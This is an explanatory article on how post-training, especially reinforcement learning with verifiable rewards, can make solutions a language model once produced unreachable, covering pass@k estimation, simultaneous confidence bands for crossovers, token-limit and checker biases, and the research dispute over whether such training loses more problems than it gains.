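# Loss of reachable behaviours in language models after post-training: how to measure it, diagnose it and repair it

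## What it means for a model to lose a behaviour

Large language models are trained in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a vast body of writing, which produces a *base model*. *Post-training* is all the training that follows, and it teaches the base model to follow instructions and solve problems reliably. It makes good answers much more likely, but it also makes answers to the same prompt more alike, an effect researchers call diversity collapse or mode collapse. In some cases, the trained model stops producing correct solutions that the base model occasionally produced. Whether this matters depends on what was lost and on what "lost" can mean for a model that samples its answers at random.

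### How a model produces an answer

A language model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to a prompt, and a user who asks once sees one sample from it. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Software draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step until it draws an end marker. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

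Most systems adjust the model's probabilities before choosing a token. *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters* (Meister, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) defines the common adjustments exactly. *Temperature*, written T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes, and as T falls towards 0 the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. If a model gives two possible next tokens 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.6 turns the 10% into 2.5%. *Top-p* sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and sets the probability of every other token to exactly zero.

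Top-p can remove good text. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) gives the example of the prompt "My name", after which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gives the word "is" a probability of 0.96. With p set to 0.95, "is" reaches the threshold alone, so the model cannot produce "My name was". Users do not always control these settings. According to OpenRouter, a service that relays requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature or top-p value in a request.

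### What post-training does to the distribution

A base model makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant breeders' rights, as text on the web plausibly might. Lambert groups the training that turns base models into better assistants into three methods.

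*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) raises the probability that the model reproduces example answers. *Preference training* starts from judgements about which of two answers is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a separate reward model to those judgements and then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the judged pairs, without a separate reward model. RLHF and DPO both normally involve a *KL penalty*, a term that discourages the model from moving far from a reference copy. *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) replaces the human judgements with an automatic check. For example, the model generates several answers to a mathematics problem, software marks each one right or wrong, and training raises the probability of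 the answers that passed.

Many models go through all three training stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces these stages in Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its "Think" version learned from about 2.3 million example answers, then from some 200,000 preference pairs, and then by reinforcement learning on roughly 105,000 prompts.

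Probabilities sum to 1, so each of these stages can make some answers more likely only by making others less likely. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call this narrowing the intended effect of post-training and add that the same pressure can make legitimate alternatives less likely. Narrowing is not in itself a fault, since training a model to refuse harmful requests narrows its outputs on purpose.

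### Why "support" needs a threshold

In probability theory, the *support* of a distribution is the set of outcomes with non-zero probability. Post-training almost never shrinks a language model's support in this literal sense, although papers often describe it as shrinking. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) explains why. The last step of a language model is the softmax, a function that exponentiates a raw score for each token and divides by the total. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, and so does every finite text that the generation rules permit. Every correct solution therefore remains possible in principle, however long the training continues.

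Exact zero probabilities do occur, but they come from the decoding settings, so a claim that a model has lost a behaviour should state those settings. Wu and colleagues sampled at the common settings of temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. Suppose that at some fork in a solution, a model gives one continuation a probability of 80% and the other 20%. The temperature changes these to 91% and 9%, and top-p keeps both. If training then shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the temperature changes it to 97.5% and 2.5%. The first continuation now exceeds 95%, so top-p removes the second. The model's own probability for the second continuation has only halved, but sampling under these settings will never produce it at that fork.

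To get a usable notion of loss, Wu and colleagues fix a question, the decoding settings and an automatic check, and define the *success probability* s as the chance that one sampled answer passes. A question counts as accessible if s exceeds some chosen threshold ε. Nobody can read s off directly, so in practice the threshold comes from the *sampling budget*, the number n of answers that an evaluator draws. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one success is

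1 − (1 − s)^n

If each try succeeds with probability s = 0.01, a budget of 256 tries produces at least one success 92% of the time. If s falls to 0.0001, that rate drops to 2.5%, and getting back to 92% would take about 25,700 tries. A behaviour is *reachable* if it is likely enough to appear within a stated budget under stated decoding settings. *Support shrinkage* means that correct solutions, or whole questions, were reachable before training but not after it.

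The same arithmetic limits what an evaluator can conclude from a sample with no successes. Wu and colleagues consider a question with no success in 8,192 independent answers. The evaluator can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the success probability s is below about 0.00037, or one in 2,700. After 256 failures, the bound is 1.2%. (When there are many failures, dividing 3 by their number gives nearly the same bound.) A behaviour can also appear lost by chance. Suppose a question's success probability is 1/256 both before and after training, and the evaluator draws 256 answers each time. There is a 23% chance of finding at least one success before training and none after it, and an equal chance of the reverse.

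### Fewer kinds of output, or fewer useful ones

A model's range of outputs can shrink, or a valid answer can stop appearing, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a puzzle has exactly three valid solutions, A, B and C, and we draw 100 answers from a model before training and after each of two different training recipes.

| Among 100 samples | Before training | After recipe 1 | After recipe 2 |
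|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 50 | 85 | 60 |
| Solution B | 8 | 12 | 10 |
| Solution C | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong answers | 40, of 20 kinds | 0 | 30, of 21 kinds |
| Different answers in all | 23 | 3 | 23 |

Recipe 1 cuts the number of different answers from 23 to 3, but it removes only wrong answers, and all three valid solutions become more frequent. Recipe 2 leaves the number of different answers unchanged and raises accuracy from 60% to 70%, but solution C disappears, and this loss can't be detected from either number.

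If C still had its old 2% chance, it would be missing from 100 sampled answers 13% of the time, so a careful evaluator would sample several hundred more before calling it lost.

### Four diagnoses

A trained model's outputs can look narrower for four different reasons, which call for different responses. The mathematics and puzzle cases below come from models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the controlled evidence comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. This evidence is not enough to determine how often each case occurs in the commercial systems.

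The loss is harmless if *only errors were removed*, as under recipe 1. A user who asks once gets a right answer more often, and a system that draws many answers and keeps one that passes a check loses only answers it would have rejected. An analyst who relies on a variety score is the most likely to be misled, because the score falls whether the lost outputs were good or bad. Karouzos and colleagues found that the share of lost variety due to removed errors differed considerably across six tasks with checkable answers.

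Alternatively, *the range of valid answers can narrow while the model still solves every question*. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. Henry ends up with 110 cookies after baking too many and dropping a few, and the question is how many he baked last year. One can work backwards from 110 or set up an equation. The base model, Qwen2.5 7B, solved the problem in 59 of 64 samples and worked backwards in 10 of them. A version trained with RLVR still solved the problem, but it never worked backwards in 64 samples, and 53 of its answers used the same equation.

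Someone who wants to know about Henry's cookies has lost nothing. The loss affects people who need variety, such as a novelist asking for ten openings, or users who approach a contested question from different values. The web page *Generative AI mode collapse*, which collects complaints about the samey prose of post-trained models, points out that the loss is hard to notice because a single output often looks better than before and the sameness shows only across a large body of outputs. Raising the temperature does little in extreme cases. If training has left an alternative token with a probability of 0.01% against one dominant rival, a temperature of 1.5 raises that probability only to about 0.2%. But the page calls temperature useless as a cure, which is too strong as a general statement.

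For viewpoints, Dierking and colleagues separate *default collapse*, in which a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective, from *steerability loss*, in which explicit instructions to take another perspective stop working. Asking for variety can remedy default collapse but not steerability loss. A model that suggests a meat recipe by default does little harm if it switches to a vegan one when it learns that the user is vegan. When Dierking and colleagues trained models on one side of cultural-value questions, the models' default answers first moved to that side. With more training, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the opposite side.

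More seriously, RLVR can leave a model failing questions it used to solve, even over many attempts. Wu and colleagues compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model called ProRL with the checkpoint from which its RLVR began, which had already learned from a larger model's outputs. On a task of counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% of the questions at the first attempt and the earlier checkpoint solved 4%. But with 1,024 attempts per question, the earlier checkpoint solved 40% and ProRL only 30%. So for at least a tenth of the questions, the earlier checkpoint found a correct answer within 1,024 attempts and ProRL did not.

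Whether users are worse off depends on how they use the model. A person who asks once is seven times as likely to get a correct answer from ProRL. Systems that rely on repeated sampling do worse, such as a program that generates a thousand candidate solutions and submits whichever passes its tests. Developers who report only first-attempt accuracy will miss this loss, so researchers also report pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts.

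Finally, *a model may no longer start a behaviour but still be able to carry it out*. Zhou and Li found this in Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They grouped solutions by their opening (the first number and the first operation). For 28 openings, a 3-billion-parameter model produced valid solutions early in RLVR but none in 320 samples per problem late in training. When the researchers supplied the opening, with a phrase as short as "Let me try: 4 *", the late checkpoint completed a valid solution with that opening 53% of the time, about as often as the early checkpoint did with the same help.

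This diagnosis can underlie either of the previous two, because a route that the model never begins may be one of several valid answers or the only one it can reach. It matters to anyone planning a repair, since a model that can still finish the work needs help with the first step and may not need to relearn the method. It matters even more to evaluators who want to show that a model will *not* do something. For any one of those 28 openings, 320 failures support the claim that the route appears in fewer than about 1% of answers to that prompt under those settings, but supplying three words, a number and a symbol raised the average to one in two.

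## Counting the problems a model can still solve

To find out which problems a model has lost, an evaluator samples many answers to each test question from the model before and after training, then compares which questions each version answered correctly at least once. The result also depends on how long an answer may run, how many questions the test contains and what the checker accepts, and any of these can create an apparent loss or hide a real one.

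### Estimating pass@k

The usual summary is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over questions. The direct way to measure it is to draw k answers to each question and record whether any of them passes. But then each question yields only a yes or a no, and the result varies a lot from run to run. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead draw a larger number n of answers, count the c correct ones, and compute for each question

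pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose 2 of 10 sampled answers are correct and k is 3. There are 120 groups of three, and 56 of them contain only wrong answers, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53.

It is tempting to put the observed success rate of 0.2 straight into the formula for independent tries, which gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, or 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. It comes out too low on average, because the failure probability (1 − s)^k is a convex function of the success probability s: an underestimate of s raises it by more than an equal overestimate lowers it. The error is worst when k is close to n. With one correct answer in ten and k = 10, the shortcut gives 0.65, although a group of all ten answers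 is certain to include the correct one. (For large n the binomial coefficients become too big for ordinary computer arithmetic, so in practice one multiplies c simple factors instead. In the example, the fraction is (1 − 3/10) × (1 − 3/9), or 0.47.)

Pass@k measures what a model can reach, but a user will get less unless they can recognise the correct answer among the k samples. Chen and colleagues tested a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems. With 100 samples per problem, the model wrote at least one program that passed the tests for 77.5% of the problems. When they picked the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, without consulting the tests, only 44.5% passed.

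The best temperature also depends on k. For a model with 679 million parameters, it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts, since larger sets of samples benefit more from variety. A trained model that solves fewer problems than its base model at k = 256 under one fixed temperature might therefore close some of the gap at a higher one.

### Which questions, and not only how many

Two models can have the same pass@k and solve different questions. Wu and colleagues therefore match the results question by question and sort the questions into four groups. A question is *preserved* if both models solve it at least once within the sampling budget, *gained* if only the trained model does, *lost* if only the earlier checkpoint does, and *never solved* if neither does. (Their own terms are preservation, expansion, shrinkage and out of support.)

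For version 2 of the ProRL model, they compared 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, logic and factual recall. They counted 2,388 preserved, 48 gained, 175 lost and 793 never solved. Three rates summarise these counts:

| Rate | Definition | ProRL-1.5B-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | preserved / (preserved + lost) | 2,388 / 2,563 = 93.2% |
| Discovery | gained / (preserved + gained) | 48 / 2,436 = 2.0% |
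| Net change | (gained − lost) / (preserved + gained + lost) | −127 / 2,611 = −4.9% |

Coverage falls from 75.3% of all questions to 71.6%, a drop of 3.7 points, because the model has a net loss of 127 questions out of 3,404. Coverage alone doesn't show how many questions the model lost and gained. The drop would be the same if it had lost 127 and gained none, or lost 500 and gained 373.

One of their comparisons used AceReason-7B, another model trained with RLVR. It and its starting checkpoint each solved 12 of 50 questions from the language part of the LiveBench benchmark, so coverage stayed at 24%. But only 10 of the 12 questions were the same, so the trained model had lost two and gained two.

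The discovery rate depends on how many questions the starting model could not already solve. ProRL's starting checkpoint solved all 40 questions of the AMC 2023 mathematics contest, so no training method could have gained any there. Wu and colleagues also use the harmonic mean of retention and discovery as a single score, which can be misleading. The highest score in their main comparison, 0.18, belongs to a small Olmo 2 model that gained 83 questions but lost 104.

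Some of the turnover will be chance. A question near the edge of the sampling budget, like the earlier example with a success probability of 1/256, can move in or out of the solved list when the model has not changed. It helps to record how many answers succeeded, not just whether any did. If training had no effect on a hard question and the two batches together contain one success, that success is equally likely to be in either batch. If they contain five, all five would fall in the batch from before training only about once in 32 cases. An evaluator can also draw a second batch from the earlier checkpoint and compare it with the first. Any questions "lost" or "gained" between these two batches are noise, and their number is a baseline for the comparison between checkpoints.

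### Answers that run out of room

Evaluators cap the length of each answer. If a model reaches the cap before stating its result, the checker marks the answer wrong, even if the model was on course to solve the problem. This tends to lower the starting checkpoint's score more than that of the model trained from it with RLVR, because the trained model often finishes sooner or more reliably.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the cap. It compares DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by RLVR, with the distilled checkpoint from which that training began. Both answered the same 1,000 mathematics problems under three caps. A *crossover* is the sampling budget beyond which the earlier checkpoint solves more problems than the trained model.

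| Token limit | Answers cut off, before / after RLVR | DeepScaleR's lead at 1 attempt | Lead at the largest budget | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8k | 30.6% / 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (64 attempts) | none |
| 16k | 15.5% / 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (256 attempts) | visible at 27 attempts, but not statistically supported |
| 32k | 5.6% / 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (64 attempts) | supported |

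At 8k tokens, an evaluator would conclude that RLVR had raised single-attempt accuracy by 19 points without any loss. When both models had enough tokens to finish, that lead shrank by more than half and a loss became visible.

The bias can also run the other way. On a set of programming problems, Yang found that DeepScaleR and ProRL both beat their starting checkpoint at one attempt under an 8k limit, and the results did not support a loss with more attempts. Under a 2k limit, the trained models ran out of tokens more often than the checkpoint, and both fell below it at every number of attempts up to 64. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) reports that raising the token limit changed pass@64 by more than fifty percentage points.

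Answer format causes a similar problem. Wu and colleagues used puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection ProRL had trained on, so ProRL generally wrote its answers in the form the checker accepted, while the earlier checkpoint often did not. The checkpoint might put spaces between the letters of a palindrome, or give prime factors as "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" when the checker accepted only the right-hand side. Counting such answers as failures would have made better formatting look like a gain in problem-solving ability from RLVR. Before comparing the models, the researchers made the instructions clearer and extended the answer-reading software to accept these variants.

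Sampling budgets must also match. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise reports that compare a trained model's pass@k with a base model's score from one or five attempts. When they reran published models under one standard set-up, scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest differed from the reported ones by 7.87 points for STILL-3-1.5B and 6.14 points for Polaris-7B. They caution that some of these gaps reflect different ways of averaging, so the gaps show how sensitive such scores are to the evaluation set-up, not how much the models improved.

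### When is a crossover real?

The usual evidence that post-training has made behaviours unreachable is a plot of pass@k against k for the base and trained models. The trained model scores higher at small k, but the base model overtakes it as k grows. The gap after that is often only a point or two, so the result might not hold on a different set of questions.

Separate error bars at each k are not enough to establish a crossover. The trained model's estimated leads over the base model at k = 100 and k = 101 come from the same sampled answers and are almost identical. If an unlucky choice of questions pushes one estimate below zero, it pushes its neighbours below zero too, so a long stretch where the base model leads can come from that one choice and should not be read as repeated confirmation. Establishing a crossover also requires showing both that the trained model is really ahead at one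 budget and that it is really behind at another.

Yang instead uses a *paired difference curve*, D(k). For every question and every k, Yang computes pass@k for both models and subtracts the base model's value from the trained model's. D(k) is the average of these differences over all questions, and is positive where the trained model has the higher average pass@k. Pairing removes the variation that comes from some questions being hard for both models. The spread of the differences across questions gives a standard error at each k.

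To estimate how far the whole curve might stray by chance, we draw one random multiplier for each question from a standard normal distribution and multiply that question's deviation from the average by it at every k. Summing the results over questions gives a curve of pure noise, in which neighbouring budgets are as strongly correlated as they are in the data. We record this curve's largest distance from zero, in standard errors, and repeat the procedure 4,000 times. If c is the 95th percentile of the recorded maxima, then D(k) plus or minus c standard errors is a *simultaneous confidence band*, which contains the entire true curve with about 95% confidence, given enough questions.

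A crossover counts as supported if the band lies entirely above zero at one number of attempts and entirely below zero at a larger number. On 1,060 competition problems at a 32k limit, the band for DeepScaleR was above zero from 1 to 10 attempts and below zero from 61 to 128. The trained model therefore first falls behind between 11 and 61 attempts. The plotted curve crosses zero at 22 attempts, but the data are not precise enough to confirm that exact point.

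Only one of the nine public RLVR models that Yang tested, at limits of 3k to 16k tokens, met this standard. It passed narrowly, and it no longer passed after a correction for the number of models tested. A failed test is weak evidence that nothing was lost. For ProRL at 16k tokens, with 1,000 questions and 256 answers per question from each model, the test had only a 14% chance of certifying the crossover in simulations based on the fitted data.

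### More questions or more answers?

An evaluator with a fixed computing budget can add questions or draw more answers to each question. The variance of the difference curve at a given k shows which is better. With m questions, it is

(1/m) × (variation between questions + sampling noise within a question)

More answers per question shrink only the sampling noise, while more questions shrink both terms. Yang calculated the effect for DeepScaleR at 16k tokens, with about a million answers in total. Using 4,000 questions and 128 answers per question from each model would detect the loss 88% of the time, compared with 49% for 1,000 questions and 512 answers per question.

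A small number of problems decides the result. In the comparison on 1,060 competition problems, DeepScaleR lost 33. If we sampled thousands more answers to the same problems, we would learn more about those 33, but not whether the next thousand problems contain 33 such cases or 10.

However, the evaluator needs to sample at least as many answers per question as the largest k they want to make a claim about, because extrapolation fails. Two questions with success probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in 100,000 will both most likely show no success in 256 answers, but in 4,096 answers the model would solve the easier one with a probability of 98% and the harder one with a probability of 4%. Yang fitted a statistical model to 256 answers per question and used it to predict the difference curve at 4,096. The point prediction had the wrong sign for two of the five training runs.

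Even direct sampling can't show that a model has completely lost the ability to solve a problem, because n failures in a row rule out only success probabilities above about 3/n. That bound applies to a single question chosen in advance. For it to hold for all 3,404 questions in the ProRL comparison at once, it would have to rise to roughly 11/n.

### Wrong answers that pass the check

Large budgets also magnify the effect of lucky guesses and checker mistakes. Suppose a model can't solve a problem, but one answer in 1,000 passes anyway. With one attempt, this adds a tenth of a percentage point to the score, too little to notice. With 1,024 attempts, the chance of at least one undeserved pass is 64%, and with 8,192 it is over 99.9%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing alone would produce this error rate.

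Guessing may not help both models equally. A model whose wrong answers vary widely is more likely to hit the right one by chance than a model that keeps repeating the same mistake. Since RLVR tends to concentrate answers, guessing could make the base model look better at large k, and the base model may have only guessed the answers to some of the questions that the trained model "lost".

Studies of written solutions suggest that correct answers reached through flawed reasoning are a serious concern. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people check solutions with correct final answers step by step for missing steps, faulty logic, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts. The readers could ignore slips that did not affect the result. Flawed solutions appeared across models and benchmarks, and they affected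 pass@k more than other measures because it counts a problem as solved if any one of k attempts gives the correct answer.

The problem is greatest for questions that a model rarely gets right. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) estimated that roughly 30% of cases with only one correct sampled answer were false positives. About half of these used a wrong method, and the rest contained smaller mistakes. Questions that disappear from the solved list often had only a few successes to begin with, so the checker is least reliable for them.

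Stronger models make such errors too. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) used 32 questions on which a baseline model had reached the correct answer only by flawed reasoning. GPT-5-thinking gave flawed solutions in 4 of 29 cases and o4-mini in 12 of 25. These questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the rates on ordinary questions are probably much lower.

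### Checking the reasoning with CoT-pass@k

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k, where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the written reasoning that precedes the final answer. An answer counts only if it is correct and a second language model, the judge, approves the reasoning. The formula is the same, except that c is now the number of answers that meet both conditions. If the judge rejects the reasoning for one of the two correct answers in the earlier example, CoT-pass@3 is 0.30, compared with a pass@3 of 0.53.

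Their judge had 8 billion parameters and assessed each solution several times. The researchers reported results under three rules, which accepted a solution if at least one, a majority or all of the assessments approved it. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR. On the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model in ordinary pass@k as k grew, and could overtake it. In CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead at every k up to 1,024. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and RLVR brought no improvement on a fifth benchmark, which contains many physics problems.

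If the judge is reliable, some reported losses are problems that the base model had only answered correctly by luck. Wen and colleagues read some difficult cases themselves and found base-model solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. But they acknowledge that the judge sometimes contradicted itself, and nobody checked its verdicts across the full set.

Taşaltı and colleagues later tested how well such judges work. They damaged 720 correct solutions in controlled ways, for instance by changing a number in the middle so that the surrounding steps no longer supported it. The original judge approved 90% of the intact solutions and 92% of those with the altered number. Two larger judges did no better, approving 93% and 98% of solutions whether or not the number had been changed. Deleting the last quarter of the reasoning also made little difference to approval rates.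 The larger judges rejected many solutions with a wrong final answer, but the original judge accepted most such solutions.

*C2-Faith* (Mittal and Arike, 2026) reports a related weakness in three leading models, which gave high scores for completeness to reasoning with substantial parts missing.

The audit means that a high CoT-pass@k is poor evidence of sound reasoning. It does not refute the examples that Wen and colleagues found by hand, because one altered number in an otherwise sound solution is a milder fault than a guess with no argument behind it, and human readers might forgive some of these slips too. The measure also seems to be becoming less useful, because the average gap between pass@k and CoT-pass@k was 19.7 points for the older Qwen2.5 models and only 4.1 for newer models. Part of the remaining gap arises because the judge sometimes runs out of tokens before it returns a verdict,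 so a solution can fall short of a majority of approvals even though no judge rejected it.

In studies of loss, a more practical option is for people to read the base model's successful answers to the disputed questions, since there are only 175 such questions in the ProRL comparison and 33 for DeepScaleR. They can check the trained model's failures in the same way. Yang went through 4,224 answers to lost questions and found no correct one that the checker had missed. Over 99% had ended normally with a readable final answer. These results rule out the token limit and the answer format as explanations for those losses.

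### A short protocol

1. Use the same version of the same questions for both models, and leave out any that appeared in the training data. Once the number of answers per question covers the largest k of interest, spend what remains on more questions.
2. Give both models the same number of attempts and the same decoding settings, and state them. If a loss appears only at large k, repeat the comparison at a higher temperature.
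3. Set a token limit that lets nearly all answers finish. Report the share cut off for each model, and check whether a higher limit changes the result.
4. Apply one checker to both models and let it accept equivalent formats. Have people read the base model's successes and the trained model's failures on the questions that appear lost.
5. Claim a crossover only if a simultaneous band for the paired difference supports both the early lead and the later deficit.
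6. Report gained and lost questions separately, with the number of successes behind each, and give the upper bound on the success probability wherever that number is zero.

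## Whether reinforcement learning loses more solutions than it gains

In most tests on open models, models trained with RLVR are right far more often at the first attempt, but over hundreds or thousands of attempts they tend to solve slightly fewer questions than the checkpoints they started from. Many researchers had expected RLVR to lead language models to new strategies, as reinforcement learning had done for game-playing programs, which found strategies that nobody showed them. Researchers disagree about how general the loss is and whether longer training would turn it into a gain.

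### The evidence that base models reach further

The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). For mathematics, the paper compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that had gone through RLVR and no other post-training. Most of these versions came from SimpleRL-Zoo, a public project that trained them on school and competition problems by *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

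Yue and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per question on six benchmarks. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of 272 university-level science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in mathematics questions with images, where RLVR had started from fine-tuned models.

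The lists of solved questions also show more losses than gains. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a run of about 50 programming problems, a trained model lost four that its starting checkpoint had solved and gained one.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it throughout training on 821 held-out problems from the same collection and on a separate benchmark, MATH500.

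| GRPO steps | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gains came before most of the losses. On the held-out problems, the first 150 steps produced about 15 of the 18 points gained at one attempt, but less than one of the 5 points lost at 256 attempts. On MATH500, the model at step 150 solved slightly more problems than the base model even with 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms at about this stage. With 256 attempts, three of the six matched or narrowly beat the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH500. So RLVR does not reduce coverage from the start. In this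 experiment, coverage fell as the model kept training on the same 2,000 problems, which it had seen almost 30 times each by step 450.

Neither the trained model's sampling temperature nor lucky guessing by the base model accounts for the base model's lead. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better but still trailed the base model. To check for lucky guesses, they read the base model's correct answers to the GSM8K questions it rarely got right, and found at least one solution with sound reasoning for 24 of 25. On the hardest AIME problems, they found one for five of the six clear cases.

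Yue and colleagues also draw the stronger conclusion that every line of reasoning the trained models use was already present in the base model. Their evidence is that the base model gives the tokens in the trained model's answers probabilities as high as those in its own more typical answers. But this test used only 16 answers to each of two problems, which is very little support for such a broad claim. They contrast RLVR with distillation, in which a model learns from solutions written by a stronger one. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current RLVR methods and leave open whether more training would eventually let the trained model overtake the base model.

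### The reply: longer training on more kinds of problem

NVIDIA researchers took the opposite view with ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They argue that a base model overtakes its trained version only in specialised fields where it already performs well, and that in other fields, long training on varied tasks lets the model solve problems it could not solve before.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report, describes training of this kind on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint that ProRL started from. The roughly 136,000 training tasks covered mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instructions with checkable requirements. Training took eight successive runs and about 16,000 GPU-hours. The developers kept a weak KL penalty for diverging from a reference copy of the model, to stop its outputs from narrowing too early. A fixed copy would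 eventually hold the model back, so they periodically replaced it with a recent snapshot and restarted the optimiser.

First-attempt accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 54.8 on logic puzzles. These gains measure how much more reliable the model became, but not whether it solves any problems its starting checkpoint could not. A checkpoint that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a first-attempt accuracy close to zero, nearly the same as one that never solves it.

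Wu and colleagues tested that on the Reasoning Gym puzzles, focusing on tasks that ProRL's developers had identified as hard for the starting checkpoint. They drew up to 16,384 answers per question. On nine tasks, both models solved every question given enough attempts. In a hard version of graph colouring, for example, ProRL was right on the first attempt 96% of the time, compared with 12% for the starting checkpoint, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three tasks, including leg counting, the starting checkpoint overtook ProRL as the number of attempts grew.

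On the remaining three, ProRL stayed ahead at every sampling budget tested. These were colouring a graph with 20 vertices, a planning task called Boxnet, and Arc 1D, in which the solver works out a rule for transforming a row of digits. Wu and colleagues suggest that the earlier checkpoint could perform the individual operations but rarely got all of them right in one answer. For example, if a puzzle takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it solves the puzzle about once in 1,000 attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds about once in three attempts. The model could already do each step, but a puzzle it would usually fail to solve in 256 attempts now takes only a few.

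Better formatting is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wu and colleagues used the more lenient checker described earlier.

### Losses and gains across eight models

Wu and colleagues counted losses and gains for eight trained models on established benchmarks other than Reasoning Gym. Each row of the table compares a model with the checkpoint from which its RLVR began. The loss rate is a fraction of the questions that the earlier checkpoint had solved, and the gain rate is a fraction of those it had not.

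| Model | Solved before, then lost | Unsolved before, then gained |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 163 of 2,563 (6.4%) | 36 of 841 (4.3%) |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) | 48 of 841 (5.7%) |
| AceReason-7B | 56 of 2,771 (2.0%) | 28 of 633 (4.4%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 86 of 2,771 (3.1%) | 26 of 633 (4.1%) |
| AceReason-14B | 23 of 2,441 (0.9%) | 8 of 509 (1.6%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, 14B | 23 of 2,497 (0.9%) | 16 of 453 (3.5%) |
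| Olmo 2, 1B (mathematics only) | 104 of 865 (12.0%) | 83 of 682 (12.2%) |
| OVR-7B (questions with images) | 4 of 785 (0.5%) | 3 of 519 (0.6%) |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. The six text models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters kept between 93% and 99% of what their starting checkpoints could solve, so their losses were proportionally small. Some of the differences between losses and gains could also be due to chance. If each changed question were equally likely to be lost or gained, a split at least as uneven as 23 to 16 would occur about one time in three, but chance can't plausibly explain splits of 163 to 36 or 86 to 26.

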